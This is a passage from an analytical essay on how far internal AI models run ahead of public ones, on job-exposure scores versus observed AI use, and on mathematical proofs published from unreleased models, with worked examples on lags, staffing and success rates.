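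These figures show no clear trend, and the choice of models can reverse the correction. Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, 23 months passed in public and 29 inside the companies, so a public doubling time of 4.5 months would become 5.7. Between GPT-4 and o1, 18 months passed in public but only 15 inside, so the same 4.5 months would become 3.75. Lifland and Jurkovic picked the first pair. The second would have shown a growing lag, which really would have meant that progress was faster than it looked.

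Even with exact dates, counting the release delay from the end of pretraining overstates it for a benchmark score, because post-training adds ability. METR tested the released version of GPT-4. If the model took, say, four of the seven months between pretraining and release to become that good, the delay for the ability METR measured was three months. The delay would then have shrunk by at most two months from GPT-4 to Grok 3, and the correction would be close to zero.

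A company may also never release its best model. One of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a large model, withhold it, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it. Rivals could then copy only the cheaper models. In that case, the release date of a cheaper model could not be used to measure a delay for the large one, which would not appear on a chart of public scores.

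Differences between companies are also a problem. Grok 3's short lag may reflect how xAI worked in early 2025, when it was a newcomer trying to catch up, and OpenAI's habits may not have changed. A trend in the frontier depends on the lag at whichever company is ahead at the time. The table also omits models that are still unreleased. A model that a company has had internally for eight months should count as a lag of at least eight months, but outsiders rarely have the information to include it.

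### Two and a half months of foresight

Another approach is to ask people familiar with both company and public information. Buck Shlegeris (2026), in *How useful is the information you get*, compares the private information available to an employee at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic with knowing what the outside world will know some months later. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and often talks to company researchers. His median guess was that the information from such a job would be about as useful to him as 2.5 months of foresight. The company employees he asked gave a similar answer, though he did not run a proper survey.

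He gives several reasons for such a low number. Competition pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them, so he doubts that employees now learn about new capabilities much earlier than outsiders do. Employees mostly know their own company's secrets and have to wait for news of other companies like everyone else. Companies also restrict information internally, although he thinks a technical employee still closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outsider like him and the chief executive. Insiders are also sometimes as surprised as the public. The reaction to ChatGPT seems to have astonished the people who built it, and the strength of DeepSeek's V3 model surprised many employees of American companies.

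Shlegeris also argues that companies have few very valuable technical secrets, since open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite having less computing power and worse data. This is his weakest reason, because developers of open-weight models probably train them partly on the output of closed models, as he concedes in a footnote, and so can come close without knowing how the closed ones work. One forum commenter on *How useful is the information you get* had the impression that companies have kept many trade secrets, and wondered whether such copying explains why open models do so well.

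Shlegeris's figure of 2.5 months estimates the value of information for making AI go well, so it should not be treated as a measured release lag. He thinks the most valuable information concerns how companies train their models to behave and what they do when that goes wrong, much of which never becomes public. He was also comparing employees with himself, and a reader who hears no industry gossip would gain more than he would from knowing what employees know. For capabilities alone, his reasoning suggests a lag shorter than 2.5 months, while the three and a half months between Mythos Preview's first internal use and the release of Fable 5 suggest a longer one. The figure is still reasonable as a rough estimate for early 2026.

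He expected the advantage to shrink in the near term, because competition would probably now prevent OpenAI, for example, from keeping a leading model to itself for seven months. But he thought this could reverse if one company pulled ahead, perhaps because its own AI systems were speeding up its research. A company with a secure lead is under less pressure to release. It could keep its best models for research and sell weaker ones, and there might be less gossip too. Companies may also sell more finished products, such as research assistants, that reveal less about the underlying model.

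In the interview study, half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question also expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while 20% expected public release. Those who expected openness cited the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. The sample is small, but the participants know the industry.

If they are right, the formula implies the opposite of titotal's 2025 warning. Suppose a leading company's capabilities double every 4 months and, over a year of internal time, its release lag grows from 2.5 months to 8.5. L′ is then 0.5, and outsiders see a doubling time of 6 months. Many would conclude that AI progress was slowing.

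### Estimating the internal frontier

With a growth rate and a lag, anyone can make a rough estimate of how far the internal frontier is ahead of the public one:

gap = growth rate × lag

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a release lag of 2.5 months would put the best internal model about 3 points (14 × 2.5 / 12) ahead of the best public one. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses a growth rate of 15 points a year, which barely changes the result. Changing the lag matters more, since 3.5 months would give a gap of 4 points, GPT-4's seven months would give 8, and o1's ten months would give 12. Time horizons grow exponentially, so the gap is a ratio, equal to 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. With a lag of 2.5 months and a doubling time of 4.5 months, the best internal model's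 horizon would be about one and a half times that of the best public model.

The estimate of 3 points may be too low for two reasons. First, the public frontier stands still between releases while the internal one keeps moving. If every model comes out 2.5 months after it first exists, and a new leading model appears every two months, the best public model is on average 3.5 months behind, and the gap is 4 points. Second, the estimate should use the internal growth rate during the months that outsiders can't yet see. If AI had doubled the pace of a company's research in that time, a lag of 2.5 months would hide 6 points.

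Comparing open and closed models helps check the method, because outsiders can measure both. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been an average of four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag would be less than 5 points. The frontier moves in jumps, and it may have been moving faster in 2026 than its longer-run average. At the 2 points a month that Epoch AI observed, a lag of 2.5 months comes to 5 points.

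The index may understate such gaps. In their mid-2026 update, the AI Futures forecasters noted that if Chinese models were four months behind American ones, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview would already exist, and they thought it probably did not.

In November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had models far more powerful than their public ones. This suggests a lead larger than 3 to 5 points, but a plausible release delay could explain it. An internal lead as large as the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 would require a delay of about seven months at the average growth rate, or four months at the faster one. Four months is only slightly longer than Fable 5 took, and concern about safety would tend to lengthen a delay. "Far more powerful" also doesn't specify a score, and employees may have been comparing an unrestricted model with a restricted one, or a model running on far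 more computing power than customers get.

Shlegeris made his estimate before the release of Fable 5, when companies still seemed to be rushing to publish. His 3 points is better treated as the low end of the range for the end of 2026. A gap of 8 points would not be surprising, and a larger one is possible if AI has also sped up research inside the companies.

Companies could replace this guesswork with measurements. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on their internal models after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The reports would give the models' scores on a few public benchmarks and describe where their abilities differ sharply from those of public models. They also want developers to report how much of their internal computing goes to internal models rather than public ones. They acknowledge that this could reveal a company's plans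 and spur its rivals to go faster, so they suggest giving the sensitive details to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay. Even delayed internal scores would show whether the lag was growing, which can't be determined from charts of released models alone.

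## Job exposure: what AI could do and what it is used for

After a company releases a model, it can take years for people to use it regularly at work. Economists who study AI and jobs therefore try to separate what AI can do from what workers do with it. In *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, Anthropic's model of the American economy in 2030, the user sets AI's capability separately from the extent of its use. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that 11 million American workers may have to change jobs, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how that affects demand for labour.

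The usual tool for individual occupations is an exposure score, which estimates how much of the work AI could speed up or take over. Some scores measure what AI can do, and others measure what people use it for.

### How an exposure score is built

Much of this work goes back to Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, whose title plays on "general-purpose technologies", such as the steam engine. They started with O\*NET, an American government database that splits 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Raters then put each task into one of three groups:

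- E0, no exposure: a language model would save little or no time, or would lower the quality.
- E1, direct exposure: a person with a tool like ChatGPT could do the task at least twice as fast, equally well.
- E2, exposure through software: the model alone would not be enough, but software built on top of it could double the speed.

The occupation's score comes from adding up the shares of its tasks in E1 and E2, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplementary ones. There are three versions:

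α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

In the human ratings, the average occupation scored 14% on α, 30% on β and 46% on ζ. More than two thirds of the ζ score therefore came from software that someone could build. Tasks in AI Impacts' survey questions likewise count as feasible before anyone has automated them. By human ratings, 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed on α, and up to 49% did when the count included additional software.

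Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when anyone would adopt these tools, and their score does not distinguish helping a worker from replacing one. They also acknowledged that their raters knew language models better than they knew the occupations. GPT-4 rated the tasks too, and it agreed with the humans about direct exposure (E1) 81% of the time. But GPT-4 and the humans each put only about one task in seven in E1, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. Agreement was closer for whole occupations, where errors on single tasks partly cancel out.

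The raters were told to consider the models then available to the public, which belonged to the GPT-3.5 family, although the researchers had already seen what GPT-4 could do. The estimates that economists now call "theoretical" exposure are therefore based on the best public models of early 2023, plus whatever software the raters could imagine.

### Theoretical and observed exposure

In March 2026 Anthropic published a labour-market study that compares this theoretical score with what people do with its model, Claude. The study combines O\*NET's task lists, the β ratings and records of Claude use from the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's regular report on how customers use its products. Its new measure, observed exposure, works in four steps:

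1. Keep the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up.
2. Of those, keep the tasks that appear often enough in work-related Claude use.
3. Give full weight to a task that users hand over completely and half weight to one that they do together with Claude.
4. Average over the occupation's tasks, weighted by the share of working time that each takes.

For computing and mathematical jobs, theoretical exposure is 94% and observed exposure is 33%. For office and administrative jobs, theoretical exposure is 90%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers have 67%. 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, have an observed exposure of zero.

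Computing workers may use AI for more than a third of their work, even though their score is 33%. Assisted tasks get half weight, so that score could mean that Claude helps with tasks taking up 66% of working time and takes over none of them. Still, some of the gap between what AI could do and what it is used for is real. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. The company suggests that legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checks can slow adoption.

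Newer ratings cast doubt on the theoretical figures as well. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) describes a method in which language models retrieve current evidence before they rate a task. The resulting scores for data entry keyers range from 39% to 52%, compared with 89% from Eloundou and colleagues. These scores are also lower than the 67% that Anthropic observed, which should be impossible if the theoretical score is an upper limit on observed exposure. One possible reason is that usage records identify the task but not the person's job. A shop owner who uses Claude to enter invoices would add to the observed exposure of data entry keyers even if the shop employs none.

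*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven sets of predictions about job exposure to AI and finds that they differ markedly because of the researchers' assumptions and methods. A single exposure figure in a headline therefore deserves little weight.

By mid-2026 people were using AI for longer and more demanding work. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with activity from coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. The figures for the whole workforce are older. In September 2025, Anthropic cited a survey in which 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023 (Anthropic, 2025).

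The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index adds a third measure, based on a survey that asked about 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own (Anthropic, 2026). Their answers were higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. The respondents were regular Claude users, though, and about 30% of them worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

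### One occupation, several forecasts

Permit officer is an invented occupation with ten tasks, each taking 4 hours of a 40-hour week. AI could at least halve the time for eight of them, but officers use it for three. They delegate one of those three completely and do the other two with AI's help in half the time.

If the model alone is enough for six of the eight feasible tasks and the other two need extra software, β is (6 + 0.5 × 2) / 10, or 70%. Observed exposure is (1 + 0.5 × 2) / 10, or 20%. The table shows how many officers an agency that now employs 100 would need for the same amount of work.

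| What the forecaster counts | Tasks | Hours saved per week | Officers needed | Extra work that would keep all 100 employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible tasks, each done in half the time | 8 | 16 | 60 | 67% |
| Tasks in real use | 3 | 8 | 80 | 25% |
| Fully delegated tasks only | 1 | 4 | 90 | 11% |

The first row shows what could happen if the agency adopted everything that is now feasible, without specifying when. The second shows what officers already do, so it is the better starting point for next year's staffing. A forecaster might choose the third if they think that help with a task makes an officer faster but only full delegation removes work from the job. None of the rows accounts for future improvements in AI models.

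The last column matters because faster work is cheaper, so people may want more of it. If quicker permits led to 25% more applications, the agency would have no reason to cut staff at the present level of AI use. All three rows may also overstate job losses. Anthropic's study cites work by economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, in which employment effects may appear only once AI has reached every task in a job. AI can't do two of the permit officer's tasks, so on that view the agency might keep all 100 officers.

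### What has happened to jobs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He later described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans", which is a claim about what AI can do. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, has reached a much less alarming conclusion from data on how people use it. Lichtenberg (2026), in a *Fortune* article on McCrory's analysis, reports that American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. McCrory found that unemployment had not risen more in jobs where people use Claude to automate many tasks than in other jobs. No occupation in O\*NET had all its tasks handled by Claude.

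Anthropic's March study had found much the same. It compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to workers with none, and the gap between their unemployment rates had not detectably changed since ChatGPT's release. The method could detect a change of roughly one percentage point, so it would have detected a white-collar recession but not a small effect.

Workers aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a result that Anthropic calls "just barely statistically significant". It found no such fall among older workers. People who have never had a job often don't appear in unemployment figures by occupation, so slower hiring can harm them without showing up in the main comparison.

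Anthropic also checked its measure against official projections of job growth to 2034. For every 10-point increase in observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower, while theoretical exposure showed no such relationship. This is weak support for use-based scores, because the projections are themselves forecasts. Anthropic notes elsewhere in the study that such government forecasts have added little predictive value beyond extending past trends.

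Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, apply Anthropic's usage data to wages and employment in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in exposed jobs, but no detectable effect on employment. Both work for Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, so their analysis is separate from Anthropic's, but their evidence on who uses AI still comes from Anthropic.

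In November 2026, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, who made the estimate, attribute the gap to people who were never hired, not to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. But only about a fifth of employees used AI at work in 2023, and few of them can have delegated much to it, so AI use is a poor explanation for the start of the decline. Other possible causes are heavy hiring during the pandemic and the rise in interest rates.

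So far, forecasts based on how AI is used have done better than those based on what it could do, though Amodei's five-year window does not end until 2030. Use-based forecasts can also lag behind effects on employment, because an employer who expects AI to do a junior analyst's work next year may decide not to hire one now, before any change appears in usage data.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known explanation of why the use of AI lags so far behind what it can do. They separate four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, the decision to use a product, and the spread of that use through society. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. They expect transformative economic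 effects to take decades, even if the methods improve quickly.

Most of those limits lie outside the model. In work where mistakes are dangerous, organisations and regulators want proof of safety first, and testing often misses problems. A sepsis-detection tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. In other work, the limits are that much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down and that people need time to change how they work. Electricity was slow to raise productivity for similar reasons, since factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

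Narayanan and Kapoor also object to measuring AI adoption by counting users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a September 2025 article in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. They add that a disappointing new model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, since their argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down.

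These are good reasons to distrust a forecast that goes straight from a benchmark score to job losses, and the employment data so far fit them well. But the figure for working hours is out of date. Twenty hours a week with Claude Code is half a normal working week, even if only a minority of workers use such a tool.

### The fastest adopters

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replied in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply mainly objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital's involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor answered such statistics by looking at what doctors use AI for. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for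 a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys are hard to reconcile, and neither measures how often doctors let AI make the decision.

The objection is much stronger when the user is the company that built the model. An AI developer needs no sales contract or regulator's approval to let its engineers use a new model, and its staff are unusually good at using AI. If the model helps them build a better one, capability can keep growing even if hospitals, law firms and the rest of the economy are slow to adopt AI.

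Anthropic's workforce offers a partial test. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, counting only agents in interactive use. The company was producing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson, while junior roles made up a smaller share of its technical hiring. But people had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff were building tools to keep track of it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that an organisation has to change before it gets the full benefit, but Anthropic was making those changes as the agents spread, not decades later.

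Some harms don't require wide adoption. If a model can find a way into a hospital's computer network, one criminal with access is enough to cause harm, even if most companies have barely started to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that society should build up its defences, because many limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system. That is sensible advice, but defenders then need to know what models can do before many people use them, and average adoption doesn't measure that.

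Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will improve itself into superintelligence, because a better design does not remove outside obstacles. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself this way. Their argument applies best to the economy as a whole, and poorly to research inside AI companies or to attacks that need only one attacker.

### What usage data leave out

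Observed exposure covers only Anthropic's products. A programmer who works all day with ChatGPT adds nothing to the score, and neither does a business that uses Claude through another company's cloud service, because Anthropic's Index includes only traffic sent directly to Anthropic. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) tests how much this matters by substituting data from different platforms in published studies, including Anthropic's, and checking which occupations remain among the most exposed. New products can also affect the usage data. Over a period that included the launch of Claude Code, database architects and software developers were among the occupations whose share of use grew most. A forecaster who saw only the totals could mistake the effect of a product launch for a change in what AI can do.

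Internal deployment is harder to see because customer data don't show how a developer's staff use an unreleased model. The public therefore depends on studies like the one by Wilmers and colleagues, who suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for other employers. It may be, but few employers have staff as skilled with AI or as much reason to use it.

Safeguards also hide some capabilities from usage data. Suppose a model could do a security analyst's most difficult task, finding unknown flaws in software, but the public version refuses. The usage data would show little or no such work, and an economist might conclude that the model isn't good enough or that analysts don't want it. If the developer then lifted the restriction for approved companies, use could jump within weeks even though the model hadn't improved.

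Theoretical scores can't fill these gaps, because raters can judge only the models they know about. If an unreleased model can do a task that everyone believes AI can't do, raters will put the task in E0, and its observed exposure will also be zero.

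## Mathematical results from unreleased models

AI companies sometimes publish the work of a model they haven't released. Outsiders learn most from this in mathematics, because they can check a proof without running the model that wrote it, though they learn much less about how often the model fails.

### The 2025 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI language model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. According to Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet, and had to write its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists marked the proofs for OpenAI. According to Scientific American's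 *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, a team of three had started the project only a few months earlier.

The models then on sale performed much worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 all fell short of a bronze medal on the same problems. OpenAI was about to release GPT-5, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not plan to release a model with gold-medal ability "for many months". A commenter on Redwood Research's blog concluded that GPT-5 might be well behind OpenAI's internal models. This was a fair conclusion, since OpenAI had in effect announced a delay between developing that ability and releasing it.

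TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could test the model until its release, and gave o3 as a reason to want such a test. OpenAI reported in December 2024 that o3 solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, but Epoch AI measured only about 10% the following April. The Olympiad result was easier to trust than that score because OpenAI published the proofs and any mathematician could check them, though outsiders had only OpenAI's word for the conditions under which the model wrote them.

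According to The Decoder, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry systems solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, a silver-medal result. Two days after OpenAI's announcement in 2025, DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini Deep Think had also scored 35. In DeepMind's case, the Olympiad's own coordinators had graded the answers. In August, Google began selling a model called Deep Think to subscribers on its most expensive plan. This was a faster version that reached only bronze level in Google's tests, and the gold-medal version went to a small group of mathematicians. Someone who read both announcements could have wrongly concluded that the gold-medal version was on sale.

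In late November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which reached gold-medal level on the same problems when given a lot of computing time. The release lag for this ability was therefore about four months, measured from OpenAI's announcement.

### Forecasts of a gold medal

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of a gold medal so soon at 2.3% and domain experts put it at 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The Institute dates the achievement to July 2025, when neither company's system was in general release, so in practice it accepted unreleased systems. Requiring a general release would have made little difference, because DeepSeek released its system before the end of the year.

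In early 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how suddenly AI will advance, published odds that an AI would reach gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano gave about 8%, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They had started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed competition whose rules required developers to open-source their AI before the first day of the exam. Yudkowsky objected that such a rule could make a prediction false even though the ability existed, and he restated his forecast as one about technical ability. The two 2025 systems met that wording but would not have met the Grand Challenge's open-source rule.

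### Hundreds of results at once

In February 2026 OpenAI tried a model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems written by outside experts, and published all ten attempts. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that at least five were probably correct and that experts had rejected one OpenAI had been confident in. Researchers had given the model limited supervision, sometimes prompting it. Because other people had chosen the problems and OpenAI showed every attempt, readers could estimate the success rate.

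OpenAI's next large announcement, in August, was harder to interpret. It presented ten new results from Astra, a model the company had not yet released. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI did not say how many. The eWeek article *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticized the omission: "The missing number is the denominator." A pseudonymous poster on a mathematics forum, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems in total, which would mean a success rate of 2%.

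On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. This solved one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. The work took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). OpenAI says in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that it began training the model on 28 August. The run must therefore have begun within about a week of the start of training, so the model had this ability long before anyone would normally have called it finished.

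The same internal model appears to have produced most or all of the results that OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an "internal frontier model", links to the Navier–Stokes announcement, and says the company is working towards releasing the model. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 the model had attempted. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), so human help with the mathematics seems to have been slight.

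The headline success rate was 372 in 4,000, or about 9%. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted only 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved (about 234, or 6% of all problems attempted) and another 27% as solved in special cases. An earlier OpenAI announcement had put the rate at 45%, presumably on a smaller or easier selection. All of these figures could be accurate, but a forecaster who had seen only the 45% figure would have expected far too much of the model on the next famous problem.

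The cost per result is higher if failed attempts are counted. OpenAI says that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt took as much, the model used the equivalent of about 32 hours for every problem on which OpenAI published a result, or about ten times the advertised figure. That would cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000, which is still cheap for a research paper. Failures may well take longer than successes, however, since the model can stop early when it finds a proof.

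### How a computer checks a proof

By 10 October, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the others and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

Lean checks the argument, so readers don't have to trust the model or the company about it. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the problem, but this is often a much smaller job. The strongest result in the October release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter lie in a strip where their real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all of them have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above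 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard library's definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake in the wording. OpenAI did not use its usual procedure for this proof, which probably needed far more than three hours of computing.

Other results are less secure. The same release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the release, and an error in either would invalidate it.

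### The Riemann hypothesis and the four-dimensional sphere

In August 2026 an Anthropic staff member asked an unreleased research version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Two mathematicians at Anthropic checked the paper on this result, two outside experts examined it, and Claude produced a formal proof. Anthropic said it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

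A little over three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof, which he had found with Claude, of the full hypothesis. The August failure had been reported correctly, but a forecaster who took it to mean that a solution was years away would have been badly wrong. A failure by an unreleased model is useful evidence about that model at the time, but companies train new models quickly.

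Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof fills more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge published it as millions of lines of Lean, with no written paper. No person could read that much, so a computer has to check it. Dupré does not say which version of Claude Alpöge used, what it cost or how many attempts failed. Without the version, outsiders can't tell whether the proof came from a released model or an unreleased one. Alpöge also described himself as "working with Claude", so it is unclear how much Claude could have done without a leading number theorist.

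The date when the ability first existed is also uncertain. The announcement gives only the latest possible date, and Alpöge had evidently had the proof for some time by then. He called the timing of his announcement "horrible" but said that he "could not live if I waited even longer", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026).

On 4 December OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that any smooth space that can be continuously deformed into a four-dimensional sphere can also be matched to it smoothly, without creases. An internal OpenAI model constructed counterexamples. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese site DoNews, describes six papers totalling about 465 pages and a Lean proof that takes a different approach from the papers. The article gives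 no figures for cost, human help or failed attempts.

The Lean proof covers the central claim, that at least one such space exists. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), a separate build report records that the checker accepted the proof. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many such spaces, which the Lean proof does not cover. The conjecture is false whether or not there are infinitely many, since one counterexample is enough. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) notes that OpenAI labels the release as raw research output.

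### Twenty solutions

A checked proof establishes that an unreleased model can solve a particular problem. If that problem is a major open one, a single proof is enough to refute a forecast that AI won't solve any by a certain date. Estimating how good the model is takes more information, because the company chose which results to publish.

Suppose that a company publishes 20 solutions to open problems, all checked in Lean, and that each attempt cost $500.

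| | 25 problems tried | 2,000 problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 1% |
| Attempts per solution | 1.25 | 100 |
| Computing cost per solution | $625 | $50,000 |

The 20 published papers would look the same in both cases, but only in the first should a mathematician with a similar problem expect the model to solve it. In the second, the model would probably fail, and a university might not be able to afford enough attempts to get one success.

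The number of problems tried matters even more if there are no Lean proofs. Suppose the company's reviewers mistakenly approve one in every hundred wrong proofs. A model that solved nothing would then produce about 20 apparent solutions from 2,000 problems, but most likely none from 25. Formal checking removes this source of error, so the Lean proofs deserve far more weight than the unformalised papers.

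Repeated attempts can also hide failures. If the company tried only 25 problems but ran the model 80 times on each, a model with a 2% chance of success per run would solve about 80% of them, assuming that the runs were independent and the problems equally hard. The company could then truthfully report an 80% success rate. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) found a similar gap in real results. The best model solved 29% of the problems in a single run, but 57% had been solved at least once by some model. Users today should expect something closer to the 29%, though the 57% is a better guide to what future models will do reliably.

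A strong model can have a low success rate if the problems are hard. Solving 20 of the 2,000 most famous open problems would be a greater achievement than solving 20 of 25 minor ones that staff had picked because they looked easy. Readers therefore need to know how the company chose its problems as well as how many it tried.

Mathematics also makes AI look more capable than many other kinds of work would, because a company can let a model fail thousands of times and have a computer pick out the one proof that works. A hospital using AI to plan a treatment, or a firm using it to negotiate a merger, has no such checker and may get only one try. The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence that unreleased models can find new ideas in a field with clear answers, but much weaker evidence about work where nobody can sort the good attempts from the bad.

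### Working around closed models

OpenAI's results prompted some mathematicians to set terms for such releases. In September 2026 nine of them, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board. The members are unpaid. Hairer (2026) says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that, apart from confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing that limits their public statements.

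AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. It then lists what companies should disclose if they run such tests anyway. OpenAI said it had drawn on these recommendations for its October release, but it followed them only in part.

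| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI provided in October |
|---|---|
| The model's name | "Internal frontier model" |
| The prompts | For ten results |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | For ten results |
| Time and cost | Estimates in hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Formal proofs where possible | Complete proofs for 42% of results |
| How many comparable problems the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 attempted |
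| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own page on GitHub |

The total was the most useful disclosure because outsiders can't calculate a success rate without it. But it doesn't show how many failures were on problems as hard as the ones the model solved.

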